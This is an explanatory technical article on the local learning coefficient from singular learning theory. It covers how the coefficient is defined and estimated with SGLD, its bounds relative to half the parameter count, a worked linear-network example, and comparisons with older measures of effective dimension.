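# Interpreting the local learning coefficient of a neural network as effective dimension and description length

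## What the local learning coefficient is and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes the shape of a neural network's loss around a trained solution. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions or billions of them, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Many settings close to the final one usually do almost as well. The LLC measures how quickly the volume of these settings shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. A higher LLC means the volume shrinks faster, so the parameters must be specified more precisely to keep the loss low.

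The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe began developing in the late 1990s. His learning coefficient describes a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defined a version for a single solution and gave a way to estimate it in large networks. People now interpret this number either as a count of the parameters a network effectively uses or as a measure of how many bits it takes to describe the network's solution. Each interpretation has a precise version that holds and looser versions that may not. The number people compute also differs slightly from the one in the theorems.

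### Losses, and regular and singular models

Let w be the full list of the network's d parameters. With parameters w, the network assigns probability p(x|w) to a piece of data x (for a language model, the next word fragment). The empirical loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the n training examples. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the true distribution q that the examples came from. Nobody can compute L for real data, so estimates use L_n instead.

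Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, writes the population loss as L(w) = S + KL(q‖p_w), where S is the entropy of the data and KL(q‖p_w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x|w)) over data from q. Since S does not depend on w, any difference in population loss between two settings of w is a difference in divergence. The divergence is zero when the network's distribution matches the true one and positive otherwise. It is also the average excess code length per symbol when data from q is encoded with a code built for p_w, which is how Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use it in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

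A model is regular if each parameter setting gives a different distribution and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small parameter changes in each direction. A model that fails either condition is singular. A coin-flip model whose only parameter is the probability of heads (strictly between 0 and 1) is regular. The model y = a·b·x + noise, with parameters a and b, is singular because different settings, such as a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6, give identical predictions.

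Neural networks are singular in many ways, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives examples. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. If a unit never switches on for the data, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output. Watanabe's rule of thumb is that any model with hidden layers or hidden variables is singular, which also includes mixture models and hidden Markov models.

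### The volume law

Take a local minimum w* of the population loss and a small ball around it in which no setting does better. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is within ε of L(w*). Here ε is the loss tolerance. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, which is always a positive rational number. The constant c is positive, and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number that determines a more slowly varying logarithmic correction. When m = 1, the correction disappears, and multiplying the tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ. The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima of L.

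Lau and colleagues illustrate the law with two losses on two parameters. The first is w1² + w2². The parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1.

The second is w1²w2⁴, with both parameters restricted to between −1 and 1. If |w2| is below ε^(1/4), every w1 in that range qualifies. For larger |w2|, w1 must be within √ε/w2² of zero. The two parts have a total area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4.

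With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the second loss is low enough on 19% of the square and the first on 0.008%. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the figures are 2% and less than a millionth of a percent. The curvature at the origin does not determine this exponent, because every second derivative of w1²w2⁴ is zero there.

The a·b·x model has multiplicity above 1 when the true slope is zero. The excess loss is then proportional to a²b², and the same kind of sum gives an area of 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm's effect on the exponent fades slowly, and at ε = 0.0001 the area is still shrinking as if the exponent were about 0.41. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, uses this loss as a test case and notes that the value a sampler should return at a realistic setting is below the limiting 1/2.

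In a regular model, each direction adds 1/2 to the exponent, as each of the two directions in the disc does, so the baseline for λ is d/2, where d is the number of parameters.

### Bits needed to halve the error

Picking out the low-loss region from the ball around it takes −log₂(V(ε)/Vol(ball)) bits, since each bit halves the remaining volume. By the volume law, this equals −λ log₂ ε plus lower-order terms, so halving ε adds about λ bits. Lau and colleagues therefore describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. For the disc, each halving takes one extra bit. For w1²w2⁴ it takes a quarter of a bit, so ε must fall sixteenfold to add one bit.

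This makes λ a rate, in bits per halving. The total number of bits also depends on c and on the size of the ball, both of which change when the network is written in different coordinates. But Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of parameters does not change λ, because it can stretch volumes only by a bounded factor. Turning the rate into a message length requires a two-part code, which first states a model and then the data.

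### The free energy expansion

The same exponent turns up in Bayesian statistics, and the estimator comes from there. Let φ be a prior over parameters. The local free energy is

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

with the integral running over the ball around w*. It is low when the ball holds a lot of probability after n examples. For large n,

F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

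The first term is the total misfit on the training data. The second is a penalty for how little room the solution has.

A rough argument shows where λ log n comes from. With n examples, settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n get almost no weight in the integral. The integral is therefore about exp(−n L_n(w*)) times V(1/n), the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. Taking minus the logarithm and substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives both the λ log n term and the log log n correction.

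The two main terms of the free energy, n times the loss and the LLC times log n, can favor different solutions. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) explains this tradeoff at more length. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another but an LLC lower by 5. The first solution has the lower free energy until 0.001·n exceeds 5 log n, at roughly 55,000 examples. After that, the second does. This is a result about Bayesian learning, and nobody has proved that the same tradeoff holds for ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent.

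The expansion assumes that the point w* has an LLC no higher than that of any equally good setting nearby, and that the model satisfies a technical requirement called relatively finite variance. That requirement holds if the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable assuming relatively finite variance is for real data.

### The estimator

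In principle one could compute F_n and solve for λ. The integral is hopeless for a large network, so Lau and colleagues sample instead. Starting from the trained parameters w*, their method draws nearby settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and returns

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)).

The volume law explains why an average loss yields a volume exponent. For simplicity, we ignore γ, take m = 1, and assume that the empirical and population losses agree. The amount of parameter space at excess loss t is then proportional to t^(λ−1), and the sampler weights it by exp(−nβt). The average of t is therefore λ/(nβ), with the constant c cancelling, and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For the disc, the average square of each coordinate is 1/(2nβ), so the average excess loss is 1/(nβ) and λ̂ is 1, as expected.

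Three settings matter most.

The inverse temperature nβ is the weight on the loss. The sampled excess loss averages λ̂/(nβ), so nβ sets the loss tolerance at which the sampler measures volume, and raising it gives samples with lower loss. Theory recommends β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. Watanabe proved that at this temperature, n times the average sampled loss matches the free energy in its two leading terms. This choice also reduces the noise from having a finite training set, because the effect of that noise on the sampling weights scales with √β. The noise shrinks slowly as n grows, since the main random error in λ̂ is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), and halving it requires raising the dataset size to the fourth power.

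Researchers often depart from the recommendation. For example, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses nβ = 300 to sample from the same distribution when measuring a related quantity on Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

The localization strength γ keeps the samples from drifting to another solution, but it also biases the estimate. For a single direction with loss a·w², the true contribution is ½, and the estimate is ½ divided by 1 + γ/(2a·nβ). *Patterning in Practice* uses nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000. At those values, a direction with a = 83 would contribute half of what it should, and flatter directions would contribute even less. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler on one trained model and found that the estimate followed a log-linear relationship with γ.

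The third setting is the step size. The sampler is usually stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves w down the nβ-weighted loss gradient of a small batch of data, pulls w back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. The step size scales all three. If it is too small, the chain barely leaves w* and λ̂ comes out near zero. If it is too large, the estimate is inflated or the run diverges and produces numerical errors. Lau and colleagues call step size the most important setting for accuracy. They advise discarding the early part of each run, before the loss levels off. In their tests on deep linear networks (networks with no nonlinear units), they kept only the last 10% of samples.

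No formula gives the right values for all three at once. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) follows a typical procedure, tuning them together and rejecting any combination where the loss spikes, fails to flatten, or settles at different levels in independent runs.

### λ and λ̂

λ is a limit. It belongs to the population loss at a local minimum, as the tolerance goes to zero, and no sampler setting enters into it. For a few models, algebra delivers it exactly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) has an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables, and a formula exists for the global coefficient of deep linear networks.

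λ̂ is a finite measurement. It uses the training loss, one value of nβ, one value of γ and a chain of limited length. Watanabe's theorem makes it asymptotically unbiased if the sampling is exact and confined to a bounded region, and the practical version meets neither condition. A Gaussian pull is not a boundary, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that, for suitable γ, it leaves the exponent unchanged. Small batches cost something too: Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, point out that formal guarantees of unbiased sampling go with them. Hitchcock and Hoogland go further and show that the standard convergence theorems for SGLD rest on assumptions that fail outright for deep linear networks with more than one layer. Estimates on those same networks can nonetheless land close to the known values, and how far that carries over to the size of estimates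 on other networks is a separate matter.

λ and λ̂ differ most clearly away from a minimum, where λ is undefined but the formula for λ̂ still returns a number. For a linear loss with gradient g, Cai finds that λ̂ is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ in the notation used here. This value is negative because the sampler has moved downhill from w* to points with lower loss, so it cannot be the rate at which a volume shrinks. A checkpoint from the middle of training may well be on such a slope, so Cai reserves the symbol λ for the limit and treats the sampler's estimate at a checkpoint as a measurement at one particular scale.

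## Half the parameter count as the baseline

An LLC estimate of 42 for a network means little without knowing the maximum possible value. At a minimum of the loss, the LLC is at most d/2, where d is the number of parameters. A regular model reaches this maximum, so d/2 serves as the baseline. Neural networks usually have a lower LLC, and mathematicians have calculated it exactly for a few of them.

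### The volume of an ellipsoid

If a regular model reproduces the true distribution at a parameter setting w*, the gradient of the population loss is zero there. The tutorial post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains that the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, equals the Fisher information matrix at w*. (RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, the name geometers use for the learning coefficient.) Regularity makes this matrix positive definite, so the loss curves upwards in every direction.

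Close to w*, the excess loss is therefore about ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). In coordinates that line up with the eigenvectors of H, this is ½(h₁u₁² + … + h_d u_d²), with every eigenvalue h_i above zero. The settings with excess loss of at most ε fill an ellipsoid that reaches √(2ε/h_i) from the center in direction i. Its volume is the product of these lengths times ω_d, the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions:

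V(ε) ≈ ω_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √(h₁h₂⋯h_d).

Each direction contributes one factor of √ε, so λ = d/2. The curvatures affect only the constant c in the volume law. If the curvature in one direction increases a hundredfold, the ellipsoid becomes ten times thinner in that direction. This adds about 3.3 bits to the description length at every tolerance, but each halving of ε still adds d/2 bits.

As Lau and colleagues note, d/2 is therefore the same at every minimum of a regular model. The constant can differ between minima, so some researchers use its logarithm as a complexity measure. The same d/2 multiplies log n in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models, and singular learning theory replaces it with λ.

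### Why λ cannot exceed d/2

At a minimum in the interior of the parameter space the gradient is zero, so in a small ball around w* the excess loss is at most C‖w − w*‖² for some constant C. For small ε, every setting within √(ε/C) of w* is therefore within the tolerance, so V(ε) is at least ω_d(ε/C)^(d/2). If the exponent were above d/2, V(ε) would fall below this bound as ε approaches zero.

The learning coefficient λ can differ from d/2 when the optimum lies on the edge of the parameter space. Suppose a coin never lands heads, and the model's one parameter p, the probability of heads, ranges from 0 to 1. The best setting is p = 0, which is on the edge. The excess loss is −log(1 − p), which is about p near 0, so the settings with excess loss below ε fill an interval of length about ε. That gives λ = 1, twice the baseline of ½. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*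 (Graziani, 2026) lists an interior optimum among the conditions for λ = d/2, along with a unique optimum, a positive definite Hessian and a prior that is not zero at the optimum.

An estimate far above d/2 therefore cannot be the LLC of an interior minimum, and the sampler is the first thing to check. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested a version of SGLD that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Above a certain step size, it returned values orders of magnitude larger than d/2, and the loss spiked during the run. They consider this an advantage because the failure is obvious, whereas plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate values with no such warning.

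The proof needs a zero gradient, so it also helps to check whether w* is a minimum. On a slope, though, the error tends to be in the opposite direction, as in Cai's example of a linear loss.

An estimate can slightly exceed d/2 because nβ is finite. For the one-parameter loss log(1 + w²), λ is ½, but perfect sampling at nβ = 10 gives 0.54 because this loss grows more slowly than a parabola away from the minimum. The excess disappears as nβ rises. An estimate below d/2 is only weak evidence that the sampler is working, since a sampler that barely moves will also produce one.

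### What the Hessian's rank determines

In a singular model some eigenvalues of H are zero at the minimum. Let d₁ be the rank of H, the number of directions in which the loss has nonzero curvature. Then

d₁/2 ≤ λ ≤ d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4.

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged and lets us write the excess loss near w* as u₁² + … + u_{d₁}² + g(v), where v holds the other d − d₁ coordinates and g has no second-order terms. Because w* is a minimum, g is never negative, so dropping it can only enlarge the low-loss region. The enlarged region has volume proportional to ε^(d₁/2), so λ is at least d₁/2.

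The upper bound depends on how fast g can grow. It has no second-order terms, and no third-order terms either, because a cubic changes sign and would make the loss lower than at w* on one side. So g grows at most like the fourth power of the distance. Every v within a distance of order ε^(1/4) therefore stays within the tolerance, and each coordinate of v adds at most ¼ to the exponent. Graziani quotes the same upper bound from earlier work, for losses that are sums of squares.

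The gap between the bounds can be wide. With a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 100,000, λ lies between 50,000 and 275,000. In a real network the rank is also hard to determine, since many eigenvalues are tiny but not zero, and the measured rank depends on the cutoff chosen for treating them as zero.

Subtracting the flat directions from d and halving the rest gives only a lower bound on λ. The tutorial post shows how badly this estimate can fail, using a loss whose Hessian vanishes at the minimum. The count gives the model no effective parameters, although the loss depends on its parameters. The simplest case is the one-parameter loss w⁴, where the count is 0 and λ is ¼. Losses with the same count can also have different λ. Two losses from the previous section, w₁²w₂⁴ and a²b², both have two parameters and a zero Hessian at the origin, so the bounds put λ between 0 and ½ for each.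 The true values are ¼ for w₁²w₂⁴ and ½ for a²b².

If the set of equally good settings has dimension s near w*, then another upper limit on λ is (d − s)/2. The two-line proof still works with distance to the set in place of distance to w*. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, proved that the global coefficient of a deep linear network equals this limit, with s the largest dimension of the set at any point. They call such networks "mildly singular". For other losses, λ can be smaller than the limit. The zeros of the loss w₁²w₂⁴ form two lines, so the limit is ½, but λ is ¼.

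### A 10-10-10 linear network

Suppose a linear network computes y = BAx, where A and B are 10 × 10 matrices, with Gaussian noise in the output. Suppose also that the data come from y = Tx plus the same noise, where T has rank 2, so its outputs all lie in one plane. The network has 200 parameters, so its baseline is 100.

Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. Aoyagi and Watanabe derived its global learning coefficient in 2005, a result that Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, use as an example. When all three widths equal k and T has rank r, the formula reduces to

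λ = (3k² + 2kr − r²)/8,

with 1 added to the numerator when k + r is odd. For k = 10 and r = 2 the numerator is 300 + 40 − 4 = 336, so λ = 42. Two checks support this. Setting k = 1 and r = 0 gives 4/8 = ½, the value found earlier for the a·b·x model with a true slope of zero. Aoyagi's later formula for linear networks of any depth, which Hitchcock and Hoogland reproduce, gives 18 − 72 + 96 = 42.

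At one minimum, B is the identity matrix and A = T. Near this point, the network can be described by the entries of P = BA and B instead of A and B, because B is invertible and A = B⁻¹P. The loss is a quadratic function of P − T, which has 100 entries, and it curves in all of them as long as the inputs vary in all ten directions. With P fixed, the 100 entries of B don't affect the loss. So λ = 100/2 = 50, half the number of entries in P, and the network behaves locally like a one-layer model with 100 extra parameters that have no effect. The same argument works for any minimum at which B is invertible.

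At the minima with λ = 42, neither matrix is invertible. A small change to both matrices changes the product by dB·A + B·dA. If A has rank a and B has rank b, these changes span all but (10 − a)(10 − b) of the product's 100 dimensions, so the loss has 100 − (10 − a)(10 − b) curved directions. Because the product has rank 2, a + b is at most 12. When a + b = 12, the remaining directions are truly flat and λ is half the number of curved directions.

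| Rank of A | Rank of B | Curved directions | λ | λ/(d/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 93 | 46.5 | 0.465 |
| 4 | 8 | 88 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 7 | 85 | 42.5 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 6 | 84 | 42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 | 42 | 0.42 |

In the last row a + b is only 4, and both matrices have ones in the first two diagonal places and zeros elsewhere. Half the number of curved directions is 36/2 = 18, far below λ = 42. The missing 24 comes from the two 8 × 8 blocks of zeros. Their 128 entries affect the output only through their product, as in an 8-8-8 network that has to learn the zero map, and the formula gives λ = 3·64/8 = 24 for that network. The remaining 36 directions are flat. From the Hessian's rank alone, we could conclude only that λ is between 18 and 59 at this point.

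The networks in the table all compute the same function, so they have the same loss on any data. Their values of λ differ because λ depends on how the loss behaves around a parameter setting. Near B = I and A = T, changes to B can be offset by changes to A, which gives 100 dimensions along which the output stays the same. Near a minimum where both matrices have rank 6, there are 116. Each halving of ε shrinks the region around the first minimum by a factor of 2⁵⁰ and the region around the second by a factor of 2⁴², so the second region becomes 256 times larger relative to the first.

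The value also depends on the target. For the same 10-10-10 network, it is 37.5 if T is zero and 50 if T is invertible. Drton and Plummer point out that this makes the formula awkward for model selection, because the penalty depends on the rank one is trying to find. In *Learning under Singularity*, Liu and Suzuki (2024) work out the case of three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a target of rank 3. The baseline is 10.5, but λ is 6, half the number of entries in the 4 × 3 target matrix.

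### What the ratio λ/(d/2) means

The 10-10-10 network's global coefficient λ is 0.42 times the baseline d/2, so each halving of the error takes 42% as many bits as it would in a regular model with 200 parameters.

The ratio can be below 1 even when every weight is needed, so a ratio of 0.42 does not mean that 42% of the weights are in use. For example, the model y = a·b·x with a true slope of 6 has two parameters and λ = ½, which gives a ratio of 0.5. Changing only one of the parameters, such as by setting it to zero, destroys the fit, but a can double if b halves. The larger network behaves the same way. At a typical minimum with an invertible B, changing any single one of the 200 weights raises the loss, even though the ratio is 0.5. When the dependence is spread over all the weights like this, the ratio does not identify any weights to delete.

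A ratio of 0.5 can also come from a model with no free combinations. For the loss w⁴, the single parameter has one best value, but the loss rises so slowly near it that λ is ¼, half the baseline.

Adding a hidden unit that never switches on raises d without changing λ, so the ratio of λ to d/2 drops even though the network computes the same function. One could instead subtract the dimension of the known symmetries from d before halving it. The 10-10-10 network has a 100-dimensional family of symmetries, since any invertible matrix can be inserted between the layers along with its inverse. The baseline then falls from 100 to 50, and the ratios for the two kinds of minimum rise from 0.50 and 0.42 to 1.0 and 0.84. Neither choice is wrong, but a ratio is hard to interpret unless its denominator is stated.

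### What is known for nonlinear networks

Few exact learning coefficients are known for networks with nonlinear units. Aoyagi derived the coefficient in 2009 for tanh networks with one input and one hidden layer, and has more recently derived it for ReLU units. Outside neural networks, exact results exist for some mixture models, Bayesian networks and factor analysis models.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound for a broader class of networks, those with N inputs, one hidden layer of H units, M outputs and no bias terms. The target is a smaller network of the same kind with H* hidden units. The bound applies at the minimum where all the weights of the H − H* spare units are zero.

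Kurumadani explains the bound on 2λ with a shopping analogy. The needed units contribute all their weights, (M + N)H* in total. Each spare unit has a budget of N, one for each input weight, and a demand for M items, one for each output weight. The items are the terms in the activation function's Taylor series, each priced at its degree. The buyer takes the cheapest items first, in fractions if necessary, until the budget runs out or the demand is met.

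For tanh with one input and one output, there is one item of each odd size 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The total size can be at most the number of spare units, and the bound on 2λ is the number of items that fit, counting fractions. With ten spare units and a target of zero, the first three items take up 9 and a seventh of the next one fits in the remaining 1, so 2λ is at most 22/7 and λ is at most 11/7, or about 1.57, against a baseline of 10. With a hundred spare units, exactly ten items fit, since the first ten odd numbers add up to 100, and λ is at most 5 against a baseline of 100. These bounds are exact for a single input, because they agree with Aoyagi's values, so a hundred tanh units around the zero function have the same λ as a regular model with ten parameters.

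With more inputs, the bound can be loose. For a linear 10-10-10 network with a zero target, it gives 50, while the true global coefficient is 37.5. The method also requires a target that the network can represent exactly and an activation function with a Taylor series, which excludes ReLU.

Graziani studied polynomial networks, whose units raise their input to a fixed power. Let D be the number of parameters minus the number of independent symmetries. At a typical function the network can compute, λ = D/2. Graziani also studied certain singular points of the set of computable functions, where no unit is redundant but the set crosses itself or forms a cusp. At a crossing, λ stays at D/2 because each branch is ordinary in its own part of parameter space. In the one case where Graziani knew every parameter setting that gives the function, D was 8 and λ was 4. At a cusp, the rank of the map from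 weights to functions drops. If it drops to r, λ is at most (D + r)/4, which is the Hessian-rank bound with the symmetries removed.

A zero target can lower λ further. The network b·(ax)² has two parameters and one symmetry, so λ is ½ for almost any target. If the target is zero, the loss is proportional to a⁴b², which has the same form as w₁²w₂⁴, and λ drops to ¼.

The algorithm for two-parameter models in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* plots each term of the loss polynomial as a point whose coordinates are the term's two exponents, and draws the boundary of the region above and to the right of those points. In suitable coordinates, if the diagonal crosses this boundary at (δ, δ), then λ is 1/δ. For w₁²w₂⁴ the crossing is at (4, 4), which gives ¼ again. Unsuitable coordinates give the wrong answer. For (w₁ − w₂)² the plot gives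 1, and it gives the correct ½ only after w₁ − w₂ is replaced by a single coordinate. Earlier methods could keep changing coordinates forever, but this algorithm always finds λ within a proven limit on the number of changes.

The same work applied the algorithm to squaring networks that reuse one 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer. All the matrix entries depend on the same two parameters, so the baseline is 1 at any depth. The LLC at the origin was 3/4 with one layer, 1/4 with two, 3/28 with three and 3/124 with five. Samplers can be tested against these values, and SGLD with a single fixed setting underestimated every one that it managed to estimate. The algorithm could also provide a check inside larger networks. If all but two weights are frozen and the remaining loss reduces to a polynomial, it can compute the coefficient of that slice exactly.

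## Effective dimension: what the number counts

Doubling λ gives the effective parameter count, the number of parameters a regular model would need to have the same λ. For the 10-10-10 linear network with a rank-2 target, it is 84, out of 200 weights. Researchers often call this the network's effective dimension, meaning the number of directions in parameter space that the data constrain. This count is exact for some losses, but for others λ is not a simple sum over directions. Sampler estimates of λ also depend on the sampler's settings, not only on the network.

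### Adding up separate directions

Suppose the excess loss near a minimum is u₁² + u₂⁴, and a third parameter u₃ has no effect on it. The integral of exp(−n·loss) in the free energy then splits into a product of three one-dimensional integrals. As n grows, the integral over u₁ shrinks like n^(−1/2), the one over u₂ shrinks like n^(−1/4), and the one over u₃ stays the same. The product shrinks like n^(−3/4), so λ = ½ + ¼ + 0 = ¾. In general, a separate direction in which the loss rises like the 2k-th power of the distance adds 1/(2k) to λ.

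Doubling the local learning coefficient gives an effective parameter count, in which a quadratic direction counts as one parameter, a quartic direction as half a parameter, and an unused direction as zero. A count of 10 can therefore come from ten quadratic directions or twenty quartic ones.

λ also carries no information about how much a direction matters to the output. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of a model that predicts a number with mean sθ and unit Gaussian noise, where θ is 1 after training. λ is ½ for every positive s. Setting θ to zero changes the predictions by a KL divergence of s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10.

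### When directions interact

The simple sum is wrong if the effect of one parameter depends on another, and it can be too high or too low. Three small loss functions from Ji and colleagues show how.

For the loss (u + v)², freezing either parameter leaves a loss that is quadratic in the other, with λ = ½. The two values add up to 1, but the joint λ is ½ because the loss depends only on u + v.

The second model computes a + b − ab, and training has set both a and b to 1. The output is 1 whenever either parameter is 1, so changing just one has no effect, and each alone has λ = 0. Testing one parameter at a time would therefore suggest that neither is in use. If we change a by u and b by v, the squared error is u²v², which has the same form as the earlier a²b² loss, so the two together have λ = ½.

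In the third, (y + x²)², λ is again ½ because the loss depends on only one coordinate, z = y + x². The loss is zero along the curve y = −x², so the low-loss region is a bent strip of width about √ε. Adding ½ for the y axis, where the loss is quadratic, and ¼ for the x axis, where it is quartic, would overestimate λ as ¾.

Ji and colleagues prove that λ = ρ/2 if the matrix of first derivatives of the model's predictions with respect to its parameters has the same rank ρ at the minimum and everywhere nearby. Under this condition, counting curved directions gives the correct λ. In the 10-10-10 network, the condition holds at the minimum with an invertible B. It fails at the minimum where both matrices have rank 2, because the rank of the derivative matrix rises as soon as we move away. This is why half the number of curved directions fell so far short of λ there.

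### The estimate for a quadratic loss

Even when every direction is separate and quadratic, the estimate λ̂ is not the number of curved directions divided by two. Let the excess loss be ½(μ₁u₁² + … + μ_d u_d²), where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. Ji and colleagues write τ for the inverse temperature nβ and r² for 1/γ, so r is the spread that the localizing pull alone would allow in each coordinate. The sampler's density in direction i is then proportional to

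exp(−½(τμ_i + 1/r²)u_i²).

This is a Gaussian, and u_i² averages 1/(τμ_i + 1/r²). Multiplying by ½μ_i gives the average excess loss from direction i. Multiplying by τ and summing gives the estimate:

λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i).

The two sampler settings affect each direction's contribution only through the product τr², which equals nβ/γ. A direction with curvature μ_i far above 1/(τr²) adds nearly ½, while one with curvature far below it adds about ½τr²μ_i, which is close to zero. A direction with curvature equal to 1/(τr²) adds ¼, the same amount that a quartic direction adds to λ, so a single estimate is not enough to tell the two apart.

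When all the curvatures are far below the threshold, λ̂ is about ½τr² times the sum of the eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature and doubles when nβ doubles. When all the nonzero curvatures are far above the threshold, λ̂ is half the number of curved directions and barely changes with nβ. Most real cases lie between these two extremes.

Take a Fisher matrix with 10 eigenvalues at 1, 100 at 0.001 and 1,000 at 0.000001. All 1,110 directions are curved, so λ = 555. A perfect sampler would return the following:

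| τr² | From the 10 | From the 100 | From the 1,000 | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 4.95 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| 10⁴ | 5.0 | 45.5 | 4.95 | 55 |
| 10⁶ | 5.0 | 50 | 250 | 305 |
| 10⁸ | 5.0 | 50 | 495 | 550 |
| Limit | 5 | 50 | 500 | 555 |

Even without sampling error, the same network at the same minimum appears to have 19 effective parameters at the first setting and 1,100 at the last. At τr² = 10², the middle group contributes nearly half of the estimate, although each of its directions adds only 9% of the ½ it could add.

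If the thousand smallest eigenvalues were zero, the estimate would level off at 55 once τr² passed about 10⁵, and twice that, 110, would be a sensible effective parameter count for any larger value. The count is stable only when there is a wide gap between the eigenvalues above the threshold and those below it.

### Older measures of effective dimension

The sum in this formula is older than the LLC. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, define the effective dimensionality of a matrix as Σ μ_i/(μ_i + z), with z a positive constant, and credit it to David MacKay's 1992 work on Bayesian neural networks. MacKay used it to count the parameters that the data determine well. With z = γ/nβ, this sum is exactly twice the estimate above. MacKay's number describes one solution at a chosen scale z, and approaches the rank of the matrix only as z goes to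 zero.

Maddox and colleagues applied the formula to the Hessian of the training loss. For ResNet18 image classifiers of various widths, the effective dimension followed the test loss once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data. They compared only models with the same parameterization, because rescaling the weights changes the effective dimension. For example, if μ = 1 and z = 1, a direction adds 0.5. If we measure that parameter in units ten times larger, μ becomes 100 and the direction adds 0.99, but it adds ½ to λ in both cases.

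They also proved that in a Bayesian linear model with more parameters than data points, n points can narrow the posterior in at most n directions, and the other directions keep their prior spread. The same limit applies to λ̂ for such a model because λ̂ is computed from the training loss, so it cannot exceed n/2, whatever the population loss.

Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, measure a whole model class instead of one solution. They use the Fisher matrix to define distances between parameter settings, and count the cubes of side about 1/√n needed to cover the parameter space. That side length is roughly the precision to which n observations can determine a parameter. The dimension is the logarithm of the count divided by the logarithm of one over the side. If the Fisher matrix is the same everywhere, and we rescale it so that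 its eigenvalues average 1, this is

Σ log(1 + κμ_i) / log κ, with κ = n/2π.

MacKay's sum, Σ κμ_i/(1 + κμ_i), is the slope of the numerator against log κ. It is therefore the rate at which the logarithm of the cube count grows with resolution, while the measure of Berezniuk and colleagues is the total growth divided by log κ. Because the total includes growth at coarser scales, their measure approaches its limit slowly.

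That limit is d if the Fisher matrix is never degenerate. *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (Datres, Leonardi and colleagues) extends the idea to degenerate matrices by mixing in the parameter count d with weight ζ. At ζ = 0 the limit is the largest rank the Fisher matrix reaches anywhere in parameter space. For the 10-10-10 linear network that is 100 for every target, whereas 2λ is 75, 84 or 100 when the target has rank 0, 2 or 10. The paper's bound on generalization error requires ζ to be at least 2/3, so at least two thirds of d is included in the number whatever the Fisher matrix is. Its experiments, however, set ζ to 0.

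*Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) gives a measure closer to λ. The paper treats the number of training examples N as an inverse temperature and defines U(N) as the increase in free energy per added example, which is approximately the test loss. The learning capacity is −N² dU/dN, which is large when extra data would still lower the test loss a lot. If the free energy is N·L + λ log N, then U is L + λ/N and the learning capacity is λ. At finite N it varies with the amount of data. For a quadratic loss with a Gaussian prior of variance r², the learning capacity is ½ Σ (x_i/(1 + x_i))² with x_i = Nr²μ_i, so a direction at the threshold adds 1/8 instead of ¼.

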